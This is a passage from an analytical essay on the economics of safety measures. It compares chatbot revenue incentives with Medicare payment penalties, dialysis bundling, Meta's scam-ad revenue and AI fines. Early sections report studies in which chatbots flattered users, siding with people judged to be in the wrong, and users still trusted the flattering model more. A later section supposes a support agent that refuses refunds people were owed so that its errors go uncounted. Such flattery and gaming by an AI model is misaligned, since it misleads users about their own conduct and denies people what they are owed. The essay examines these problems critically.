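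The amount at stake has grown quickly. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August 2026, when the service had more than 1 billion weekly users. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate in early December at $2 billion before the holiday shopping period and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last. The pre-holiday rate is equivalent to about 6% of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projects for 2026.

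Ads also make free use a source of revenue, which it was not in 2025. In its ad test, OpenAI let free users turn off ads but gave them fewer messages a day if they did.

Subscription income is also at risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said in April that subscriber churn remained a challenge. A manager with that problem would hesitate to add any feature that might make the product less pleasant.

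The end of GPT-4o, by contrast, probably cost OpenAI little. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with the original GPT-5. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people. They protested loudly, and some tried to build copies using the version still sold to software developers. If all 100,000 had paid $20 a month for a Plus subscription and then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, less than 0.1% of its projected revenue for the year. Before removing GPT-4o, it had also given newer models some of the warmth that people valued in the old one. Removing the model once so few people used it is weak evidence of what the company would have done in mid-2025, when GPT-4o was the default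 for everyone.

### What people prefer in experiments

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of flattery, which ChatGPT's user numbers can't do because other things also changed in 2025. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the most thorough of these experiments.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved about 48% more often than people who answered the same questions. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which forum members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

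Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to approve or disapprove. People who received approval became more convinced that they were right, by 25% in the live chats and by more in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 10% in the live chats.

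Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions about 13% higher.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the harmful feature also drives engagement, but their data only partly support this. They recorded ratings on a seven-point scale right after a single exchange and did not observe whether anybody came back. A 13% higher rating does not mean 13% more use, let alone 13% more revenue. People who enjoy flattery at first may tire of it, as ChatGPT's users did in April 2025. The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, so the figures compare outright approval with outright disapproval. A safer model that questions users gently might lose less appeal than these results suggest.

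The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, with some warm and human-like and others neutral. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or intention to return, but approval did. OpenAI has tried to win users back by making its models warmer without making them more agreeable. This result gives some reason to doubt that warmth alone would be enough, but the evidence is weak because participants read only one reply to an imagined problem. Tone may matter more over months of daily conversation.

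### What happened when social media became less toxic

Evidence on actual use and advertising comes from social media, which has depended on attention for revenue for much longer. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter ads. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen participants, and did so for six weeks without telling them, usually hiding each text in less than half a second. A program scored each text, and the extension hid any that roughly three in ten people would call rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. It hid 7% of what these users would otherwise have seen.

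| Outcome per person per day | Change | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 other sites, such as Reddit | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

In percentage terms, the number of Facebook ads fell about three times as much as the time spent there. Under the revenue formula for advertising, the two would fall equally if the number of ads per minute stayed constant, so ads per minute must have dropped too, by about a fifth. A deployer that estimated its loss from time alone could badly underestimate it. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since the sample was small.

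Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues use average ad prices to estimate that the experiment cost the two platforms $440 in total. At the 2022 US price for Facebook ads, $6.72 per thousand views, showing each user 2.3 fewer ads a day would cost a platform about 46 cents per user per month, or about $460,000 a month for a million such users.

Advertisers could make up the difference by paying more to appear on a cleaner site. The paper casts doubt on this, noting that Twitter's average ad price fell after Elon Musk bought the company, when many advertisers worried about offensive content, but soon recovered. Still, the 61% fall, from $1.75 per thousand views in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, seems a large response, even though the price had reached $2.23 by 2024. Advertisers may well care more about toxicity when it gets into the news than when a platform quietly reduces it.

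The increase in time on other sites shows a form of split savings. Users and society benefit from less toxic content, while the platform that removed it loses income and competitors gain some of the attention. When people saw fewer toxic posts, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This also benefits other users, but the platform can't charge them for it.

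The fall in use also does not mean that users lost something they valued. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that people wanted to be paid more to read further hateful posts than similar neutral ones, so they may have clicked on things they would have preferred to avoid. Profane posts had no such effect.

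These results may not fully apply to chatbots, because toxic posts come from other users while a chatbot's flattery comes from the product itself, and the study covered only desktop browsers. The study is relevant mainly because it observed behaviour and counted ads, which the experiments on flattery did not. Removing a small share of content that was harmful but attractive reduced advertising by a much larger share.

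### Whether trust repays the loss

OpenAI responds that its interests match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and subscribe for the long term. On this view, a company that gives up some usage today regains it through loyalty, and the calculation for adopting a safety feature looks bad only because it covers too short a period.

After GPT-5, OpenAI reported better responses on suicide, self-harm and mental health from GPT-5.2, and growth recovered in the same months. That suggests a company can sometimes regain lost use through better design without giving up the safety improvement. The April update also shows that people can turn against flattery once they notice it.

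Users' trust is a less reliable reward for safety improvements when they can't see the harm. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues placed more trust in the model that misled them about their own behaviour, and often described it as objective or fair. Serious harm is also rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The remaining users have little reason to notice a fall in that figure, and so little reason to reward it.

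Loyalty also takes years to build, while the 5% goal in the Code Orange memo had about two months to run. A health plan that paid for diabetes care could lose the patient before the savings arrived, and a chatbot company can likewise lose a user to Gemini before trust forms. Through greater trust, a company probably recovers part of the cost of fixing failures that embarrass it in public. There is no good evidence that it recovers much of the cost of fixing harm that stays private.

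### A worked example

The payment structures that hospitals have tried are easier to compare when applied to the same problem. A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 users and earns a contribution margin of $2.00 per user each month, or $2,000,000 in total. This margin rises and falls in proportion to use.

The company develops a feature that recognises harmful long conversations and interrupts them. It cuts total use by 3%, which lowers the margin by $60,000 a month, and it costs $10,000 a month to run. Each month it prevents 20 serious harms, such as a hospital admission after a delusional episode. Nobody pays the company for preventing them. The $2.00 already allows for computing costs, so the first two terms of the adoption sum combine into one:

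−$60,000 − $10,000 + $0 = −$70,000

The shortfall is $70,000 a month, or $3,500 for each harm prevented, which is close to the $4,250 per infection that the hypothetical hospital lost. The hospital's insurer could have covered that loss from its own savings, but here the savings go to the users, their families and whoever pays for their medical care.

For trust alone to close the gap, the feature would have to attract or keep about 36,000 users (3.6% of the user base) who would otherwise be absent each month, since each user now brings in $1.94 a month instead of $2.00. Most people never encounter the feature.

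The shortfall depends heavily on how much use the company loses. With a 1% drop it is $30,000, or $1,500 per harm, and with a 5% drop it is $110,000, or $5,500 per harm. The company can measure the drop fairly easily by giving the feature to a random half of its users. Counting the 20 harms is much harder, because a chatbot company rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended, whereas a hospital records an infection in the patient's file.

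## Refusing to pay for harm, and fining it

A payer that can identify a harm from its bills can refuse to pay for it or fine the provider for letting it happen. Medicare began refusing payment in 2008 and imposing fines in 2012. Hospitals barely responded to the loss of payment, and researchers still disagree about how they responded to the fines.

### Medicare's refusal to pay

In 2005 Congress told Medicare to choose conditions that are costly or common, that move a patient into a higher-paying diagnosis group, and that hospitals could reasonably have prevented. Since 1 October 2008 Medicare has paid as though a listed condition were absent, unless the patient already had it on admission. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions* now lists 14 categories, including objects left inside patients after surgery, severe pressure ulcers (bedsores), injuries from falls and infections from urinary catheters.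 The rule applies only to hospitals that Medicare pays a fixed rate per stay. CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions (HAC) in Acute Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS) Hospitals* (2008) lists cancer hospitals, children's hospitals and hospitals in Maryland among those exempt.

One of CMS's billing examples concerns a stroke patient with a severe pressure ulcer. Medicare pays $8,030.28 if the patient arrived with the ulcer and $5,347.98 if it developed in the hospital, so the hospital loses $2,682.30. But if the patient whose ulcer developed in the hospital also catches pneumonia, which is not on the list, Medicare still pays $8,030.28. It ignores the ulcer, but pneumonia is also a major complication, and one is enough to put the stay in the highest-paying stroke group.

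McNair and Luft (2012), in *Enhancing Medicare's Hospital-Acquired Conditions Policy to Encompass Readmissions*, point out that this can happen even when a single mistake caused all the damage. If a hospital transfuses the wrong type of blood, Medicare deletes the code for the transfusion error but still counts the codes for the injuries it caused.

Medicare's rule against paying for hospital-acquired conditions changed few payments. McNair, Luft and Bindman (2009), in *Medicare's policy not to pay for treating hospital-acquired conditions*, modelled six of the conditions using California's 2006 records. The conditions appeared in 0.11% of Medicare stays, and the rule would have lowered the payment in only 3% of those cases, or about one payment per hospital every six years. Medicare's actual count was higher. Meyer, in *CMS no-pay policy hasn't reduced hospital-acquired conditions*, reports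 3,416 changed payments in 2009 and net savings of $18.8 million, or roughly one stay per hospital per year at $5,500 each.

Many of these harms also become apparent only after the patient has gone home. McNair and Luft estimated that Medicare was paying $103 million a year for readmissions caused by the listed conditions, 38 times the maximum they expected the rule to recover.

In *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (2012), Lee, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether the rule reduced infections, following 398 hospitals and hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011. They tracked two infections on Medicare's list, bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters. For comparison, they also tracked pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which was not on the list. If the rule worked, the two listed infections should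 have started falling faster after October 2008, and the pneumonia should not have.

All three infection rates had been falling for years, and the rule made no measurable difference to any of them. After adjustment for the earlier trend, the ratio of the infection rate after the rule to the rate before it was 1.00 for bloodstream infections, 1.03 for urinary infections and 0.99 for pneumonia. Hospitals with many Medicare patients responded no more than the others. The study doesn't show whether hospitals prevented more falls or pressure ulcers, but with so little money at stake there is no strong reason to think they did.

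### How the readmissions penalty works

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare's payments to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. The cuts began in October 2012 and continue today. CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* lists the adjustment factors for discharges from 1 October 2026. The programme first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, and Medicare later added chronic lung disease, heart bypass surgery and hip or knee replacement.

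The fullest account of the arithmetic comes from the economist Atul Gupta. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, estimates the programme's effects, and Gupta's appendix works through the formula. For each condition, Medicare takes the share of a hospital's patients who went back to any hospital within 30 days of discharge, over three years. It adjusts that share for how ill the patients were and divides it by the average across hospitals. A result of 1.2 means 20% more readmissions than expected. Then:

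penalty rate = sum over conditions of (ratio − 1, or zero if negative) × payments for that condition ÷ all Medicare base payments

Medicare cuts all of the hospital's inpatient base payments by that rate. Congress capped the rate at 3%, and fewer than 5% of hospitals reached the cap in 2015.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 heart-failure patients a year at $6,000 each, which brings in $1.2 million of its $40 million in Medicare base payments. An average hospital with similar patients would see 40 of them return within 30 days, and this one sees 48. The ratio of 48 to 40 is 1.2, so the penalty rate is 0.2 × $1.2 million ÷ $40 million, or 0.6%. A 0.6% penalty on $40 million costs the hospital $240,000.

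This penalty comes to $30,000 for each of the eight extra readmissions, five times what the hospital receives for a heart-failure stay. It is that large because Medicare calculates the excess as a percentage of the 40 expected readmissions, then applies that percentage to the payments for all 200 patients. The penalty for each extra readmission is therefore larger when the expected readmission rate is lower.

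If Medicare had refused to pay for the eight readmissions, it could have taken back about $48,000 at most. Refusing payment can never cost a hospital more than the payment for the harm itself, and for the pressure ulcer it cost $2,682 or nothing. A deduction from all Medicare payments can exceed that amount, up to the 3% cap. *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?* (Ziedan and Kaestner, 2021) puts Medicare's share of hospital revenue at about 35% and the typical profit margin at about 4%. On those figures, the maximum penalty takes about 1% of revenue, or about a quarter of a typical hospital's profit.

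However, the fine depends mainly on the hospital's revenue from the penalised condition, because, as Gupta notes, its total Medicare income largely cancels out. If the hospital in the example received $80 million from Medicare instead of $40 million, its penalty rate would halve and its fine would still be $240,000. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no larger improvement where Medicare patients filled more of the beds, but under this formula there is little reason to expect one.

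The design leaves some hospitals with no financial reason to improve. A hospital with below-average readmissions pays no fine and earns no bonus, and one whose fine would be far above the cap saves nothing by improving slightly. *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Does Not Provide the Right Incentives* criticises the cap and the multiplier on those grounds, among others. The fines also arrive late. The 2012–13 fines depended on patients discharged between July 2008 and June 2011, and Congress passed the law more than halfway through that period.

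In 2014, Medicare added a programme that fines hospitals for hospital-acquired conditions. It takes 1% of Medicare revenue from the worst-performing quarter of hospitals, which partly makes up for the weakness of the 2008 rule. According to *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, Medicare imposed $956 million in penalties in 2019 under this programme, the readmissions programme and a third that pays for general performance.

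### What hospitals did about readmissions

Gupta compared hospitals that expected larger and smaller penalties, and attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions over the period to the programme. Better care accounted for about half of the fall, and the rest came from hospitals admitting returning patients more selectively.

An earlier version of the study, *The Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2018), reports that when patients came back to the emergency department within 30 days, hospitals became much less likely to readmit their own former patients, whose readmissions would count towards the penalty, but no less likely to admit patients whom another hospital had discharged. Hospitals more often placed their own returning patients under observation instead, which means treating and monitoring someone as an outpatient, sometimes overnight. The patient may lie in a bed similar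 to an inpatient's, but Medicare does not count the stay as a readmission.

The same version found no significant change in readmissions between days 31 and 60, which carry no penalty. Gupta takes this as a sign that the fall in the first 30 days was not part of a general trend. The result is a little hard to reconcile with the claim about better care, though, since better care might also be expected to keep some patients out of hospital in the second month.

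Ziedan and Kaestner dispute the main finding. The penalty is zero up to a ratio of 1 and rises from there, so if hospitals respond to it, their later readmissions should show a bend at that point. They found little sign of one, and argue that most earlier studies used methods that fail basic checks. They also doubt that hospitals could do much to prevent readmissions, because MedPAC judged only 11% preventable and two-thirds happen after the first week, when the patient's behaviour and outpatient care matter more than the hospital stay.

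Ziedan and Kaestner also argue, less convincingly, that most hospitals know in advance whether they will be fined and so have little reason to change. They infer this from the fact that over half of hospitals paid a penalty in every one of the first five years. But the fine grows with each readmission, so the hospital in the example would save $30,000 by avoiding one, even if it was certain to be fined again.

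A later study, *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, found that hospitals with larger penalties in 2016 improved more by 2019. About a third of that association was regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Hospitals very probably changed which patients they admitted, because a national trend would not explain why they treated their own former patients differently from those of other hospitals. It is still unclear how much care improved.

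Hospitals can also game the figures through coding. Medicare adjusts for illness using diagnoses that the hospitals themselves record, so a hospital that records more of them appears to have sicker patients, and its ratio falls. Ziedan and Kaestner cite earlier work by Ziedan that found no sign that patients' characteristics shifted with a hospital's penalty status. Under the 2008 rule, a hospital can avoid the loss by recording a bedsore as present on arrival or by leaving an infection out. McNair and Luft cite gross under-reporting of urinary catheter infections in routine data. But the records they studied predate the rule and still contain errors that would have cost hospitals money under it, so careless record-keeping is probably part of the explanation.

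A more serious worry is that patients died because hospitals were reluctant to take them back. Wadhera and colleagues (2018) reported that after 2010, deaths in the 30 days after discharge shifted upwards for heart failure and pneumonia and downwards for heart attack. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera and colleagues, 2018) also found deaths rising for heart failure and pneumonia, but the rise began before the programme and did not speed up or slow down when the programme was announced or introduced. The two teams disagree mainly about what would have happened without the penalty.

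*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) reports that heart-failure readmissions fell twice as much among Black patients as among white patients, while deaths stayed stable among Black patients and rose among white patients at the same hospitals. If avoided readmissions were causing the deaths, the larger rise would more likely have been among Black patients. Gupta found fewer deaths after heart attacks, but a working-paper version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* reports suggestive evidence of harm to the patients whom hospitals stopped admitting. Both findings can be true, because better care for most patients can hide harm to a few. Whether avoided readmissions caused heart-failure deaths remains unsettled.

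### How large a fine must be

A fine gives an organisation a financial reason to prevent a harm only if

fine × chance of detection > margin lost by preventing the harm

The margin lost should include the cost of the safety measure, so the right-hand side is the shortfall per harm prevented. Medicare's 2008 rule falls well short. If the payment changes in 3% of cases and drops by $2,682 each time, the expected loss is about $80 per case, whereas a surgical complication in a Medicare patient added $1,749 to a hospital's margin in the study by Eappen and colleagues. The two figures cover different conditions, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The readmissions penalty does better on both the size of the fine and the chance of detection. The fine is a multiple of the original payment, and detection is almost certain because Medicare receives the bill for the second stay, even from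 a different hospital.

The hypothetical chatbot's safety feature costs the company $3,500 for each serious harm it prevents. A regulator that detected one harm in ten would need to fine the company at least $35,000 for each harm it detected to offset that cost. The table shows how this minimum changes with the loss of use and the chance of detection.

| Fall in use | Shortfall per harm | Fine if 100% detected | Fine if 10% detected | Fine if 1% detected |
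|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 3% | $3,500 | $3,500 | $35,000 | $350,000 |
| 5% | $5,500 | $5,500 | $55,000 | $550,000 |

The chance of detection matters more than the loss of use, but nobody outside the company knows that chance, and the company partly controls it. The conversations are stored on the company's own servers, and a company that pays $35,000 for each harm somebody finds has a reason not to search for harms, or to keep the results private. A regulator would probably need a separate, larger fine for concealment.

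A fine that just covers the shortfall may also be the wrong size. If each harm costs the victim and others $16,000, about the price of an average Medicare hospital stay, spending $3,500 to prevent it is worthwhile. If it costs them $500, a fine large enough to force adoption wastes money. A fine equal to the cost of the harm divided by the chance of detection leads the company to adopt the measure only when it is worthwhile. With a 10% chance of detection, that fine is $160,000 in the first case and $5,000 in the second.

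### Meta's scam advertisements

Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, are unusually direct evidence of a company making this comparison. Reuters reported on them in November and December 2025, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion.

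The comparison with fines used a narrower category, scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a well-known brand or public figure. Meta earned $3.5 billion from these ads every six months. It regarded fines as certain, so the problem was their size rather than the chance of detection. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, about seven weeks of that income. According to a November 2024 document, the income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

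Removing these ads would cost Meta less than the revenue they bring in, because it sells its ad space by auction. When it removes a scammer, the next-highest bidder takes the slot at a somewhat lower price, much as a full hospital refills a bed. Meta's tests of "penalty bids", which made suspected scammers pay more to win an auction, suggest that some measures cost little. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the tests showed fewer scam reports and only a slight fall in ad revenue.

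Even so, in the first half of 2025 managers barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. That limit was under 4% of the half-year's income from the legally riskier scam ads, and it also had to cover revenue lost when legitimate ads were blocked by mistake. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud.

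Meta did respond to the threat of fines where it thought they were close. In October 2024, executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with a plan to concentrate on countries where the company feared regulatory action soon. Meta aimed to gradually cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods, from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

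In China, where Meta sold more than $18 billion of ads in 2024, a special team cut the share of revenue from banned ads from 19% to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share had risen to about 16% by mid-2025. This suggests that the obstacle to halving the share quickly was not technical.

Meta disputes much of this account. Stone said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. According to Stone, the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, Meta has no policy of acting only when forced, and the China team was always temporary. Stone also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The documents are a selection, and some may record one team's opinion. But even if the legally riskier ads brought in half of what Meta estimated,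 they would earn $3.5 billion a year, compared with a fine of up to $1 billion.

### Fines that AI deployers face

The largest fines an AI regulator can impose are in the European Union. The EU's AI Act bans, among other things, manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. OpenAI projects revenue of $35 billion for 2026, and 7% of that is about $2.5 billion.

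For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies. If the hypothetical chatbot company has $30 million in annual revenue, its maximum fine is $2.1 million. Its shortfall is $840,000 a year, so the safety feature would pay for itself only if the company expected at least a 40% chance of the maximum fine each year. For a large company with the same shortfall, a chance of about 2% would be enough.

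These sums hold only if skipping the feature is illegal, which is doubtful. It is not obvious that a company uses a manipulative technique when it trains a model on users' ratings until the model flatters them, and regulators would also have to link the model's behaviour to significant harm. The Act therefore deters blatant manipulation well but does little about a model that is too agreeable.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, can be enforced without finding each harm. Companies that offer chatbots designed to simulate a relationship must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that they are not talking to a person. An inspector can easily check for the reminder by using the product. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that doesn't comply.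 Over a 30-day month, that is up to $450,000, more than six times the hypothetical chatbot's monthly shortfall. But the law requires only the measures it names, and a general assistant may fall outside its definition of a companion.

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, could seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation, more than the $35,000 needed in the chatbot example. But it can generally do so only when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule. A first offence under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices usually brings an order and no fine.

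California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation against large developers that fail to publish safety plans, follow them or report serious incidents. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 15 minutes. The law may work through publicity, but the fine alone would not change a product decision.

In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and for inadequate age checks. The fine was substantial for a small company, but it was for breaches of privacy law, so Luka would not have paid less if fewer users had come to harm. Court damages do depend on the harm, but victims can win them only if they know enough to sue.

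### Refunds

A refund is the contractual version of Medicare's refusal to pay, and it is also limited to the price of the service. Most chatbot users pay nothing. OpenAI's standard American consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month, the limit is $240. Even if every victim claimed that amount, it would be far less than the $3,500 per harm that the hypothetical company saves by leaving the feature out.

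Business contracts are more promising because the customer can often see the error. Suppose a support agent earns its deployer $0.99 per resolved request, and a second check on each request costs 5 cents in computing and prevents one wrongful payout per 100 requests. The check costs $5 for each error prevented, so the deployer loses less by skipping it and refunding the $0.99 fee for each error. A contract that charged the deployer $10 per wrongful payout would make the check worthwhile if the customer caught more than half of the errors, which it might well do from its own accounts.

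Deployers would resist unlimited charges of this kind, and software contracts commonly cap total liability at about a year's fees. The cap matters little for small, frequent errors like these, but it removes most of the deterrent against rare, very expensive ones. A customer would also have to define a wrongful payout tightly. Otherwise the deployer could avoid the charge by making the agent refuse doubtful refunds that people were owed, and those refusals might never be counted.

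## One price for a course of treatment

Under a bundled payment, the provider pays for any extra care within the course of treatment, whether or not anyone has noticed the mistake that made it necessary. A fine, by contrast, depends on somebody finding the harm and tracing it to the organisation responsible.

In 2011, Medicare made this change for kidney dialysis clinics across the country at once. The new payment method changed treatment much more than Medicare's refusal to pay for hospital-acquired conditions had, and it imposed some costs on other providers.

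### A drug that earned money by the dose

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most American patients go to a clinic three times a week, for three to four hours each time. Nearly all of them have anaemia, a shortage of working red blood cells, because failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates the body to produce those cells. Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone sold by the drug company Amgen, relieves the anaemia and reduces the need for transfusions.

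Medicare covers people with kidney failure at any age. Before 2011, it paid clinics about $128 for each dialysis session and paid separately for each dose of epoetin, according to *The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2022). From 2005, the epoetin payment was the drug's average sales price plus 6%, or about $9.50 per 1,000 units. A clinic that bought at the average price made about 54 cents on every 1,000 units, and the large chains, which got discounts and rebates, made more. Epoetin accounted for as much as 25% of revenue and up to 40% of profits at DaVita, the largest chain.

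The revenue share is plausible because in 2009 the average patient received about 59,000 units a month, which brought the clinic roughly $560 on top of about $1,660 for 13 dialysis sessions.

Meanwhile, evidence was growing that high doses were dangerous. A trial published in 1998 found more deaths and heart attacks among dialysis patients with heart failure whose doctors used epoetin to raise their red blood cells to normal levels. Another, in 2006, found more deaths and heart problems among people with kidney disease who were not yet on dialysis. The obvious safety measure was a smaller dose. It required no new equipment or staff, but it reduced the clinic's income.

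### What the warnings achieved

In March 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added its most prominent type of warning to the drug's label and told doctors to use the lowest dose that would avoid transfusions.

Thamer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of safety warnings on ESA prescribing among dialysis patients*, compared the 30 months before the warning with the 30 months after it. The average weekly dose fell 7%, from 19,486 units to 18,191, but they found no significant change attributable to the warning after adjusting for the existing trend.

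Nonprofit clinics cut their doses significantly right after the warning, but for-profit clinics, which treated about four-fifths of the patients, did not. This fits a financial explanation, but not all chains followed the pattern. One of the two largest for-profit chains reduced its doses after the warning, while the largest nonprofit chain, which had been using much less of the drug, increased them.

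The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked use of epoetin and similar drugs over a longer period. The figures below, from GAO's *End-Stage Renal Disease* (2012), show use per patient relative to the 2007 average.

| Quarter | Use relative to 2007 | What happened in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2009 | +2.1% | |
| July–September 2010 | −4.6% | Medicare published the final rules for the bundle |
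| October–December 2010 | −13.0% | |
| January–March 2011 | −21.8% | The bundle began |
| April–June 2011 | −22.1% | The FDA revised the label, on 24 June |
| October–December 2011 | −36.8% | |

More than three years after the first warning, use was less than 5% below its 2007 level. Over the next five quarters it fell by about a third. Much of the drop came before the bundle took effect, presumably because clinics could not change every patient's treatment at once and had known the new rules since August. *Trends in anemia management in US hemodialysis patients 2004–2010* reports the same pattern at one medium-sized provider, where typical doses barely changed between 2007 and 2009 and then dropped sharply in 2010.

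### What the bundle changed

From January 2011 Medicare paid a single price, initially about $230 per session, for dialysis, epoetin and 21 other drugs. After that, each 1,000 units of epoetin cost an average clinic about $9 and brought in no extra revenue. Per-result pricing for AI has much the same effect on computing, which adds to the seller's costs but not to its revenue.

By the time doses levelled off, the average monthly epoetin dose was 49.4% below its peak under the old system. As epoetin use fell, clinics increased their use of intravenous iron for several months. Iron lets a patient manage on less epoetin, which made it a cheaper way to treat the anaemia.

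Two other events in 2011 could each explain part of the decline in the second half of that year. In June the FDA revised the label again, removing the recommended range for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In the middle of the year, one large chain renegotiated its supply contract with Amgen, and its doses fell. Neither event easily explains the earlier decline, since more than half of the fall between the third quarter of 2010 and the end of 2011 came before the new label.

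Medicare also put vitamin D injections in the bundle, and their use fell even though the FDA had issued no new warning about them. According to GAO, it went from 3% above the 2007 level in the third quarter of 2010 to 16% below it in the first quarter of 2011. The payment change is the most plausible reason for both declines.

*Payment systems for dialysis and their effects*, a 2023 review of 59 studies, reports that use of anaemia drugs fell in the US but not in the comparison countries. Doctors in those countries had access to the same trials, so medical evidence alone is unlikely to explain the fall, although the revised label was also specific to the US.

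### How altitude separates cause from effect

It is harder to tell whether the smaller doses helped patients. Doctors give more epoetin to sicker people, so a simple comparison makes the drug appear to cause anaemia. Eliason and colleagues avoided this problem by using each clinic's elevation.

At high altitude the air contains less oxygen, and the body responds by making more iron available. Epoetin then works better, so patients need less of it. Clinics near sea level gave larger doses and earned more from the drug under the old payment system. When bundled payment began, they could save more by reducing doses.

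Both groups of clinics experienced the same national changes in medicine. Any lasting difference between mountain and coastal patients, such as how much they exercise, existed both before and after the bundle. If transfusions or deaths changed more at the low-altitude clinics, the likely cause is the larger dose cut there. Figures from the appendix illustrate this comparison.

| Clinics | Units per patient per month, 2009 | Units, 2012 | Patients transfused per month, 2009 | Transfused, 2012 |
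|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by altitude | 63,280 | 36,710 | 2.56% | 3.26% |
| Highest fifth by altitude | 52,350 | 30,430 | 2.44% | 2.88% |

The low clinics cut the dose by about 4,650 units more than the high clinics, and their transfusion rate rose by 0.26 percentage points more. That is about 0.056 points for each 1,000 units cut. The full analysis, which covers 461,477 patients and adjusts for age, other illnesses and the individual clinic, gives almost the same figure, 0.057.

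Eliason and colleagues then applied their estimates to a 9.6% fall in dose. That is how much doses fell when they compared patients with themselves before and after the bundle began, and it is the most cautious of their estimates. A cut of that size had these effects:

- 4.2% fewer deaths
- 3.5% fewer hospital stays for heart problems
- 13.0% more blood transfusions

At the rates in their data, that is one death avoided for every four or five additional transfusions. In a revised version, *Measuring Clinical Effectiveness in Practice*, Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2023) express the same result as a ratio, with 1% more epoetin raising the death rate by 0.4%.

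The transfusion result is much firmer than the result on deaths, which is barely statistically significant. The margin of error for deaths runs from almost no reduction to about 8%. The unadjusted death rates, at least as rounded in the appendix, did not fall more at the low clinics, so the finding on deaths depends on the adjustments. The estimate for heart problems is even weaker than the one for deaths.

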